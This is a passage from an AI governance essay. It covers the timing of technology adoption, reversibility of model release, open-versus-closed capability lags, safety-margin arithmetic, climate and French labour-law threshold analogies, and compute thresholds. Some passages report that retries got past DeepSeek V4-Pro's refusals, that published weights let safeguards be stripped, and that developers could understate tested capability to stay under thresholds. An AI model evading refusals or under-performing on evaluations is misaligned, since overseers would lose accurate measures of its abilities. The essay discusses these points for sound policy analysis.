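After the first couple of decades, the faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because its eventual damage would be larger and a short delay matters less when most of its benefits lie far in the future. This holds only in sectors where the damage would exceed the benefits. In sectors with smaller potential damage, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

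The dates in the table shouldn't be taken as a timetable for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 percent by doubling the median answer AI experts gave in a survey about existential risk, and they warn that the right values are hugely uncertain. The model also treats danger as a fixed property of the technology, so a decade without disaster lowers the estimated risk. But a decade without disaster from weak AI models may be little evidence that a much stronger one is safe.

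Acemoglu and Lensman find that private companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order, because the uses that harm society most can do little harm to the company responsible. A uniform tax slows adoption but can't change the order. They show that some version of a "regulatory sandbox" always improves on leaving companies alone. In a sandbox, sectors below a chosen level of potential damage may use the technology freely, and those above it must wait until a set date. This is a threshold on uses, and it requires only a rough idea of which uses are worst.

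### When learning requires release

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same assumption about technology. They defend it by saying that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but acknowledge that early use may also teach people how to use it safely.

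This is a serious objection for AI, since companies learn a good deal about misuse by watching their users. If the company in the example can find out whether its model is dangerous only by releasing it, it learns nothing from a year of waiting, which costs it $10 million. But if it published the weights, it would learn too late to act. It could do better by offering the model through its own servers for a year. Suppose this earns $5 million and would cause $20 million of damage if the model is dangerous. The plan is then worth 5 − (0.2 × 20) + 80 = $81 million, slightly more than waiting and far more than publishing. The need to learn from use therefore favors a release that the company can withdraw, provided the damage in the meantime is small.

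Another alternative is to let companies release models and make the companies pay for any harm the models cause. The economist Joshua Gans finds that such after-the-fact rules, particularly legal liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability doesn't delay harmless models. But it is weakest for the harms that most concern proponents of AI thresholds, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and a court may be unable to trace an attack to one downloaded copy of a model.

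Waiting has drawbacks even when it provides useful information. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that delay often reduces the total benefit gradually and sometimes means missing an opportunity altogether. Early regulation can also be hard to undo. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments acting on incomplete information may lock in badly designed rules, though it still favours building the capacity to govern AI now. A threshold with a scheduled review is easier to correct than one that can only be changed by a new law.

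### What can't be undone

The argument for a lower threshold applies only to steps that are hard to reverse, and almost anything can be described that way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A more useful test is what a developer could still do after discovering that a model is dangerous.

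| Step | What the developer can still do | What it can't take back |
|---|---|---|
| Offering access through its servers | Watch for misuse, ban users, add safeguards, withdraw the model | Answers already given and harm already done |
| Publishing the weights | Warn people and help them defend themselves | Every copy that someone has downloaded |
| Losing the weights to a thief | Close the security gap and warn people | The stolen copy and any copies made from it |
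| Letting dangerous knowledge spread | Help people defend against it | What people have learned |

In its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the difference between the top two rows. Once the weights are public, the developer can never again monitor users or withdraw the model, and anyone can remove its safeguards. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI didn't even need to do so with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts.

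Publication also has benefits that a threshold would delay. AISI notes that users can run open-weight models privately and cheaply, adapt them, and study their safety in ways that require the weights. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI platform Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached its network. These benefits should be weighed against the potential harm, like the $10 million and $100 million in the example.

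Offering access to a model through a server is only partly reversible. A company can shut the model down, but that would not stop an epidemic the model had already helped someone start. Withdrawing a model may also be hard once people depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools even if they turn out to harm learning.

### How much time a threshold on closed models buys

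A threshold that applies only to closed models, which users reach through a company's servers, can hold back a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it too. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by four months on average between January and May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better, using a measure of ability that combines scores from many tests. When they required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

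Epoch warns that its method may understate the delay, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

For cyberattacks, AISI found that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it used fewer tests.

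The shrinking delay may not be a lasting trend. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation in which Kimi K3, a newer open model, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American systems. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the delay on cyber tasks at six to seven months. Because these estimates come from different tests, they are better evidence for a delay of roughly four to seven months than for any trend.

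Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level of cyber ability in January and its developer guards it perfectly. On these estimates, anyone could download a comparable model between May and August. The threshold would then have delayed public access by four to seven months, which AISI describes as preparation time for defenders. The delay is longer if the threshold applies during development, before the closed model's release, because the estimates cover only the time between the two models' releases.

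Preparation time is useful only if defences reach people before it runs out. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Defenders who use the preparation time to find and fix weaknesses may therefore also be showing attackers where to look, and installing fixes quickly matters as much as developing them quickly.

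Holding back closed models can still be useful when open ones are available, if the open ones are less capable. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when GLM-5.2 appeared, amid claims that it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working independently. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 less capable than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks and significantly behind the strongest closed models. The debate therefore still mattered, but GLM-5.2's arrival showed that the administration had limited time.

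### Deriving a safety margin

Safeguards take time to build, and developers test only now and then. If capability grows at a steady rate, the safety margin needed to cover both delays is that rate multiplied by the sum of the time between tests and the time needed to build safeguards.

Take three illustrative inputs. Ability doubles every four months, tests are three months apart, and safeguards take six months to build. In the worst case, a model passes just below the action level at one test, and the developer discovers the crossing only at the next, three months later. The safeguards are ready six months after that. Ability has by then grown for nine months, or 9/4 doublings, which multiplies it by about 4.8. To be ready in time, the developer must start at

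1 / 2^(9/4) ≈ 21 percent of the dangerous level.

The test may also understate what the model can do. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that letting one model process more text on cyber tasks it had failed raised the length of task it could complete half the time from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a factor of 3.4. If a test might understate ability by that much, the developer must act when the measured result is about 6 percent of the dangerous level (21 percent divided by 3.4). For example, if danger begins at tasks that take an expert 100 hours, work on safeguards should start when the measured result is about 6 hours.

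The inputs change the answer a great deal. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Start at this share of the dangerous level if the test is accurate | Start at this measured share if the test may miss a factor of 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 6% |
| Ability doubles every 5.7 months | 33% | 10% |
| Ability doubles every 8 months | 46% | 13% |
| Tests are one month apart | 30% | 9% |
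| Safeguards are ready to switch on at once | 59% | 17% |

The eight-month doubling time is an older estimate for cyber tasks from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives 5.7 months for models released since 2024. A developer who relied on the older estimate would start work on safeguards when the model reached 46 percent of the dangerous level. If ability instead doubled every four months, the model would pass that level less than five months later, before the safeguards were finished.

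The last row shows how much of the margin comes from building safeguards late. A developer can get the same result by pausing development and keeping the model secure until the safeguards are ready. The six months spent building them then add nothing to the margin, because the model's ability doesn't grow during that time.

The calculation assumes that somebody knows what level of ability is dangerous and can measure ability on a scale where doubling is meaningful. Task length is such a scale, but there is no obvious equivalent for how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The calculation also assumes smooth growth. AISI reports that two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. A jump that large between two tests could use up most of the margin.

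### The cost of a wide margin

If the test turns out to be accurate, a developer that acts at 6 percent starts 16 months before its models become dangerous, though it needs only nine months. A company that releases a model every two months would put about eight harmless models through the procedure first. Its staff might reasonably come to see the threshold as a formality, and its managers would have a good argument for raising it. By the time a dangerous model arrived, the company might no longer take the threshold seriously enough. This is a conjecture about how people respond to false alarms.

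A developer can limit this cost by attaching modest duties to the early warning. At 6 percent, it could test more often and assign engineers to the safeguards, without yet restricting any customers. If better tests showed that the model was far from dangerous, the company would have lost some staff time. Some developers have gone further and switched on full safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. This is more expensive but reduces the risk of leaving a dangerous model underprotected.

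The margin should also depend on whether the threshold governs publishing a model's weights or offering access through a server. A company can't add safeguards to weights it has already published, so the margin doesn't need to include time to build them. It should still allow for error in the test, because attackers can keep looking for abilities the testers missed. If the test could understate a model's ability by a factor of 3.4, the model should measure below about 29 percent of the dangerous level before publication, and lower still if people are likely to find better ways of using it. For server access, the developer can allow less for error, as long as its monitoring would catch misuse before the damage was done. A single threshold for both would be too strict for server access or too lax for published weights.

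## What happened to limits in other fields that were breached or gamed

Few AI thresholds are old enough to judge by their results, but the limit on global warming is. Nearly every government accepts it, none faces a penalty for missing it, and in September 2026 the United Nations conceded that the world would pass it. French labour law is the opposite case, because it set a cutoff so exact that firms adjusted their size in response.

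### From 2°C to 1.5°C

In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside anything seen in several hundred thousand years, but he had no estimate of where serious damage begins. German government advisers settled on 2°C in 1995, European ministers adopted it a year later, and countries had accepted it at UN climate talks by 2010. Small island states, which expected to lose land to the sea well before that point, pressed for 1.5°C. The parties to the 2015 Paris Agreement aim to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In 2018 the UN's panel of climate scientists calculated that limiting warming to 1.5°C meant cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by about 2050, which gave governments a date to plan for.

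The world has warmed by about 1.4°C and should pass 1.5°C within years, according to Geo News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Every year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' pledges with the 1.5°C limit. In its October 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP called a breach of more than 0.1°C "imminent and unavoidable". The table compares UNEP's projections for 2100, from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), with those of a separate research group, from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

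| If governments... | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| keep their current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| also meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| also meet every net-zero target | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

Projected warming was 3 to 3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. The projection under current policies has therefore fallen by 0.2 to 0.7°C in eleven years. Emissions are still growing, but more slowly. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) puts their average growth at 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and 0.8 percent a year since.

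### What the limit changed

The temperature limit's influence is clearest where people cited it as the reason for a decision. In 2019 Britain replaced its legal target of an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2050 with net zero, after its official advisers had worked out what the Paris Agreement required. The same year the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the government to cut emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The figure came from scientists' estimates of the cuts rich countries would need to make to keep warming below 2°C. Thousands of companies have also submitted emissions targets to the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks them against pathways to the Paris goals, although companies can miss the targets it approves.

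A global limit helps less in deciding what any one party must do. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030. An appeal court threw out that figure in 2024 because it could not derive one company's share from the global goal. Governments face a similar problem with their 2025 promise to triple the finance that helps poorer countries adapt to climate change. A year later, at the COP31 summit in Antalya, they could not agree on a baseline or a way to track progress, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports. Until they agree on both, nobody can tell whether a country is keeping the promise.

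Crediting the limit with lower emissions requires evidence that climate policies cut emissions and that the limit brought about those policies. The evidence that the policies cut emissions is good. El Balad's *تقرير أممي* (2026) reports that UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies and found that measures in the power sector had cut emissions by 9 percent on average, while carbon taxes and trading schemes had cut them by 5 to 13 percent.

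The second is harder to establish. UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming and spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025), but a UN agency has an interest in a UN treaty's success. Yamide Dagnet of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, attributes progress on clean energy to "economics, security and health concerns" in allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft*. LBC's *World faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* reports that carbon emissions from fossil fuels fell by an estimated 0.4 percent in 2026, which the researchers behind the estimate attribute to solar power, wind power and the Iran conflict. A country whose oil supply was in danger would buy cheap solar panels even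 without a 1.5°C limit.

Government policy helped make solar panels cheap, however. Germany began paying generous guaranteed prices for solar power in 2000, which helped create the market in which manufacturers learned to cut costs. That was fifteen years before the Paris Agreement, but after Germany had endorsed the 2°C limit. We can't know what would have happened without the limit, so how much credit it deserves is a judgment. It probably deserves a good deal for net-zero laws and their target dates, and much less for recent investment in solar and wind, which now often cost less than the alternatives.

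The timing also counts against a strong effect. Climate Action Tracker projected 2.7°C of warming under current policies from 2021 to 2024, 2.6°C in 2025, and 2.7°C again in 2026. It describes collective action as having stalled for five years, a period in which the limit was more prominent than ever and clean technology spread fast. Some of the movement in such projections comes only from how they are calculated. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* points out that a third of the 0.3°C fall in UNEP's projection in 2025 came from a change of method.

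### The case against a single number

In *Ditch the 2 °C warming goal* (2014), David Victor and Charles Kennel urged governments to drop the 2 °C target. They thought it was effectively out of reach and let politicians look serious while achieving very little. They also objected to using average surface temperature, because it varies for reasons unrelated to policy, the oceans absorb most of the extra heat, and governments control neither. They wanted governments to track several "vital signs", such as the concentration of carbon dioxide and the heat in the oceans, and to set goals they could act on directly.

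In *Climate advisers must maintain integrity* (2015), the German climate policy researcher Oliver Geden accused scientific advisers of making the target look achievable on paper. Whenever emissions failed to fall, modellers could assume that people would remove more carbon dioxide from the air later in the century, so advisers could keep telling politicians there was just enough time. Carbon Brief's headlines on UNEP's annual reports fit his description fairly well. In 2016 the world had "only three years" to save 1.5°C, and in 2019 the target was "slipping out of reach". UNEP declared the chance lost in 2026.

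*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, including Geden and the geographer Mike Hulme, 2019) warns that when a deadline passes and the world looks much the same, some people may decide that the warnings were false and others that it is too late to act.

Defenders of 1.5°C reply that harm increases gradually with warming, so a missed limit can still be worth returning to. In a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *'We Must Pull Out All the Stops'* (2026), the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj called UNEP's findings "sobering but actionable" because action now can still prevent much greater harm. Climate Action Tracker goes further and wants warming brought back to around 1.2 or 1.3°C by 2100. The gradual increase in harm is a good reason to keep cutting emissions after a breach, but a weaker defence of 1.5°C in particular, since the same reasoning would apply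 if governments had chosen 1.6°C.

### What the breach did to effort

UNEP responded to the breach by changing the pathway against which it measures countries. The old pathway assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020, and emissions in 2035 would exceed it by 25 billion tonnes even if countries carried out their pledges in full. The new pathway starts in 2025 and allows warming to peak at 1.7 or 1.8°C before returning to 1.5°C, with about an even chance of success. This change alone reduced UNEP's estimate of the gap by more than a third, to 16 billion tonnes.

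The new pathway is in some ways harder than the old one. It requires emissions cuts of 5.7 percent a year until 2035, up from 5.0 percent under the earlier benchmark, and the removal of about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. In Borenstein's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says*, Stanford's Rob Jackson likens this to stopping a train and backing it up. He calls it the best hope but says it is "absolutely not" likely.

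UNEP also measures the gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will deliver. That gap narrowed in 2026, largely because the United States left the Paris Agreement and UNEP stopped counting its pledge, according to Mail & Guardian. Anyone who measures effort by the distance to a target should therefore check whether the target has moved, as it does when an AI company raises a capability threshold as its models approach it.

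Governments also had no plan for the breach. "None of our plans are prepared for that," said Debra Roberts, who helped write UNEP's September report on overshoot, in The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026). In Karnofsky's terms, the Paris Agreement had an "if" but no "then", because it named a temperature to avoid but didn't say what governments would have to do if they reached it. An AI threshold that specifies the response in advance is better designed in this respect.

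There is little sign so far that the breach either revived effort or ended it. Climate Analytics, a research institute that has long defended the limit, worried that the September report might prompt apathy (*UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'*, 2026). Climate action has been stalled for five years, so the September 2026 admission can't have caused the stall, although the expectation of failure may have contributed.

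COP31 followed two months later and ended without an overall agreement. The final draft reaffirmed 1.5°C and acknowledged that the world would exceed it, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. The European Union refused to sign because the text did not mention moving away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and write that many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weakness on finance. In both accounts, countries disagreed about who should do what and who should pay, but the 1.5°C figure stayed in the draft. Similarly, the students in the laboratory games agreed on a safe total and then contributed less.

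Smaller groups did make progress on narrower goals. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that about 80 countries signed up to a target of getting 35 percent of the energy people use from electricity by 2035. This is close to what Victor and Kennel recommended, since a government can influence how much of its transport and heating runs on electricity far more directly than it can influence global temperature.

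### Firms that stop at 49 employees

The temperature limit applies to all countries together, so no country crosses it alone. A legal cutoff that applies to each party separately avoids that weakness but gives each party a reason to stay just below it.

French firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, such as sharing profits with staff and following a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. Until a 2017 reform, they also had to set up a works council at that size. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied the effect of this threshold in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms fell sharply at 50 employees, with a cluster just below. Some firms that could have grown evidently chose not to.

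The economists estimated from the shape of that cluster that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Their main estimate of the loss to the whole economy was 3.4 percent of GDP. The loss was this large because productive firms stayed too small and French wages did not fall enough to keep everyone employed. With fully flexible wages, it would have been 1.3 percent. Workers lost most, and small firms gained. These estimates depend on the economists' model of how firms grow, whereas the cluster at 49 is visible in the raw data.

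*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared the headcounts that firms reported with counts derived from payroll records. Much of the cluster at 49 disappeared in the payroll data, which suggests that many firms had under-reported their headcount rather than limited it. If so, the law did less economic damage than the first study implies but failed more seriously, because workers at those firms were missing protections they were owed.

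An AI developer near a threshold has the same two options. It can keep a training run just under a compute threshold, or it can leave the model unchanged and understate the measurement. Understating is easier with a capability threshold, because testers who don't try hard to draw out a model's abilities will get a low score, and there is no equivalent of a payroll record to check it against. The French case also suggests that the temptation grows as the duties become more burdensome. A developer has little reason to avoid a threshold that only requires it to send a letter to a regulator.

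A cutoff can work as intended even when developers deliberately stay just below it. If the measured quantity is a good proxy for danger, a developer that stops just short of the cutoff has built a slightly less dangerous model. By contrast, a French firm that stays at 49 employees to avoid the rules that start at 50 is no better for its workers than a firm with 50, so its restraint achieves nothing.

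### A 2°C target for training runs

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) proposed an AI version of the climate target, under which the largest training runs would grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year between 2020 and 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this limit allows 58 percent growth a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Training runs had been growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

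Nardo reasoned that the 2°C target had given the climate movement a clear, measurable goal and a shared idea of success, even among people who disagreed about policy. Nardo's proposal therefore included no policy for reaching its target and no official justification for it, so that people with different reasons and plans could support the same number. Nardo also thought little would be lost by going slower, because society needs five to ten years to absorb a shock the size of ChatGPT.

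The ceiling starts from 10^24 FLOP in 2022, which gives a limit for any year Y of

10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP.

Nardo's ceiling for 2026 is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It doesn't reach 10^25, the threshold for extra duties under the EU's AI Act, until 2027, so before then it would have forbidden every model large enough to fall under those duties. If training runs had kept growing at the rate Nardo cited, the largest in 2026 would be about 16 times the limit.

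Nardo fixed the starting date in the past to prevent gaming. If the limit started from the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a higher one could stall the talks while models grew. The drawback was that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was already about 18 times over the limit for 2023. Under the target, OpenAI could not have released it until March 2029.

The comments under *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* contain most of the arguments that later proposals for a compute ceiling have had to answer. One reader worried about an overhang, in which chips keep improving while training runs stay the same size, until somebody ignores the limit and leaps far ahead. Another pointed out that the ceiling would rise faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and the first conceded the point. But an overhang could also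 build up because companies were buying many more chips, and a developer that ignored the ceiling could use the whole stock at once.

A second, political objection was that countries and companies without a GPT-4 of their own would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Nardo replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had also let existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The critic answered that those powers could threaten anyone who broke the rules, which OpenAI could not do, and that several countries outside the treaty had still built nuclear weapons.

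Another commenter asked why the limit should rise on a schedule at all, since climate policy doesn't allow a fixed amount of warming every decade. This commenter preferred a pause until researchers understood the systems better. Others proposed capping the yearly improvement on a basket of tests, as economists track inflation with a basket of goods. The person who suggested this soon noticed that developers would move into areas the basket didn't cover.

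When asked about enforcement, Nardo said several times that this was a target and not a policy. The 2°C limit on warming can fairly be described the same way, and the world is still going to miss it even though it gained a treaty, national pledges and a yearly audit.

Nardo's target also depends on a measurement that is harder than counting FLOP, because it has to reflect what a model can do. To stop developers from evading the limit with better algorithms, Nardo counted an "effective" training footprint. If a new method reaches the same test score with a third of the computation, every FLOP spent using it counts three times, so a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 9 × 10^24, over the limit for 2026. The size of the adjustment depends on which test is used, because a method may help a great deal with mathematics and hardly at all with biology.

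No government or company seems to have adopted the target, and the last mention the forum lists is from July 2023. The target had already been breached when it was proposed, and it failed Karnofsky's condition that a goal be ambitious but achievable. Later campaigns for AI "red lines" have mostly sought to forbid particular uses and abilities rather than limit a rate of growth.

### How far the comparison with temperature holds

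| | Global temperature | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed measurement | One unit and a common baseline | No common unit; results depend on the test and on elicitation |
| Link to what people control | Roughly 0.1°C for every 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | No fixed rate between computation and ability |
| Number of actors | 194 parties to the Paris Agreement | A few companies at the frontier |
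| Speed | About 0.1°C in five years | Large changes within a year |
| Reversibility | Slow and uncertain for temperature, impossible for some damage | Possible for a model on a server, impossible for published weights |

Even a temperature limit is ambiguous when readings are close to it. Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026) reports that 2024 was more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times and September 2026 was 1.63°C warmer. Neither counts as a breach of the Paris limit, because scientists judge it by averages over decades. But everyone can look up the same temperature figures and argue only about how to average them, whereas two laboratories that test the same AI model may disagree about what it can do.

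The second row of the table probably matters more. Scientists know roughly how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, so they can convert a temperature limit into an emissions budget and ask each country about its share. Nobody has a similar formula for how much training makes a model dangerous. A target for AI capability would therefore give developers a shared worry, but none of them could work out from it how much to hold back.

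AI limits have an advantage over climate targets because only a few companies lead AI development. The Paris Agreement has 194 parties since the American withdrawal, according to ESG Today's *Goal to Limit Climate Change to 1.5°C Out of Reach*, and UNEP finds that 63 countries reduced their emissions over the past decade while 124 increased theirs. But a small group has less protection against one member leaving. The other parties' emissions cuts still reduce warming without the United States, whereas a single developer that abandons a capability limit could cause the harm that all the others had avoided.

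"Returning to 1.5ºC doesn't mean we return to the same world we left," Roberts says in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. The closest AI equivalent to returning after an overshoot is a company withdrawing a model from its servers after discovering a danger. A company can't withdraw a model whose weights have been published, so in that case the argument that a missed limit is still worth returning to can apply only to the next model.

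The biggest difference between the two cases is speed. UNEP could call the breach unavoidable while long-term warming was still about 1.4°C, because the climate changes slowly and its causes are well understood. If an AI ability doubles every four months, as in the earlier calculation of a safety margin, it grows eightfold between one annual report and the next. A developer may then discover that a model has crossed a threshold only when testing the finished model.

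## What the data show about training compute as a stand-in for danger

The European Union, California and New York have all written training compute thresholds, measured in FLOP, into law, largely because compute is easy to count. But a compute threshold directs attention well only if models above it are more dangerous than models below it, and remain so as training methods improve.

### Counting the operations

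A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The usual estimate of training compute is therefore

6 × parameters × training tokens.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to

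6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Llama is at nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under the 10^26 that California and New York use. A developer chooses both inputs before training begins, so it already knows roughly where a model will fall.

Training compute can also be estimated from chip use. Meta reported about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format Meta used. If the chips ran at 40 percent of that speed, the total was 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 16 percent more than the formula gives. The two estimates are close enough for legal thresholds that are a factor of ten apart, but both depend on figures that Meta supplied.

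Training compute is harder to count for some models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of the network. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion in the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Using 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The lower figure is closer to the number of operations the computers performed. But Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objected that neither the European nor the American rules of the time specified how to treat such models, and she would have counted the computation for every expert.

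People also disagree about which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only pretraining, the long first run on a huge body of text. In the models they looked at, later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the compute used, and at most 14 percent if one small robotics model is excluded. The preamble to the EU's law suggests counting everything that improves the model before release, including the generation of artificial training data. The choice made little difference in 2024, but it matters more for newer reasoning models, which developers train further by rewarding correct answers to hard problems.

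### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter for several practical reasons. It is easy to measure and known early, and a cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. With a given method, a developer who cuts compute to avoid the threshold ends up with a less capable model.

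They also add a step to the chain from compute through capability to risk. More compute directly reduces a model's prediction errors, and fewer errors tend to bring more capability. All three links, from compute to errors to capability to risk, are loose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correlation at each step is 0.8 and that nothing else connects compute with risk. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, which would make compute a mediocre proxy for risk even though each step is fairly strong.

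Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, so they want test results to determine most safeguards. If tests showed that a model above the compute threshold was harmless, its developer could drop the precautions.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that critics who would rather measure dangerous abilities directly are in effect asking for expensive tests on every new model, which large companies could afford and startups couldn't. This is a good argument against abolishing compute thresholds without another way to choose which models to test. It doesn't settle where the threshold should be or how long it will stay useful.

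Compute thresholds have already worked poorly in biology. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker reports that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, yet did not appear to be clearly riskier than earlier models. Galactica-120B could also work with biological sequences, but it probably fell outside this threshold because they were not the main part of its training data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for specialised biological tools. These tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, so many laboratories could exceed the threshold, and data quality matters much more.

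### How many models cross the lines

In March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of reaching each threshold in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and running at 40 percent of their top speed, then added 50 percent for failed runs and other mishaps. On those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP cost about $10 million and 10^26 about $104 million. Very few companies had spent that much on one model, but many had spent $10 million. Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected when drafting the law.

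The early counts fit Clark's prediction. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in Europe, Inflection-2, that its developer had officially reported as over 10^25 FLOP. They also knew of a few others, such as GPT-4, that outsiders estimated to be over that threshold. By April 2025, about 30 models were above it and two were above 10^26. But one company can account for several models, so the number of regulated companies has probably grown more slowly. Clark also doesn't say how many companies the law's drafters expected it to cover, so it is hard to tell how far off they were.

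*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each training compute threshold by the end of 2028.

| Line | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These totals are cumulative, and more new models cross the thresholds each year than the year before. On the median forecast, more than twice as many models will have crossed the 10^26 threshold by the end of 2028 as had crossed the 10^25 threshold by April 2025. If the threshold is instead kept at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date, the number of new models crossing it is nearly flat, at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

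Falling prices are part of the reason. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $10 million in 2024 would cost about $2.8 million in 2028, which a small startup or a university consortium could pay.

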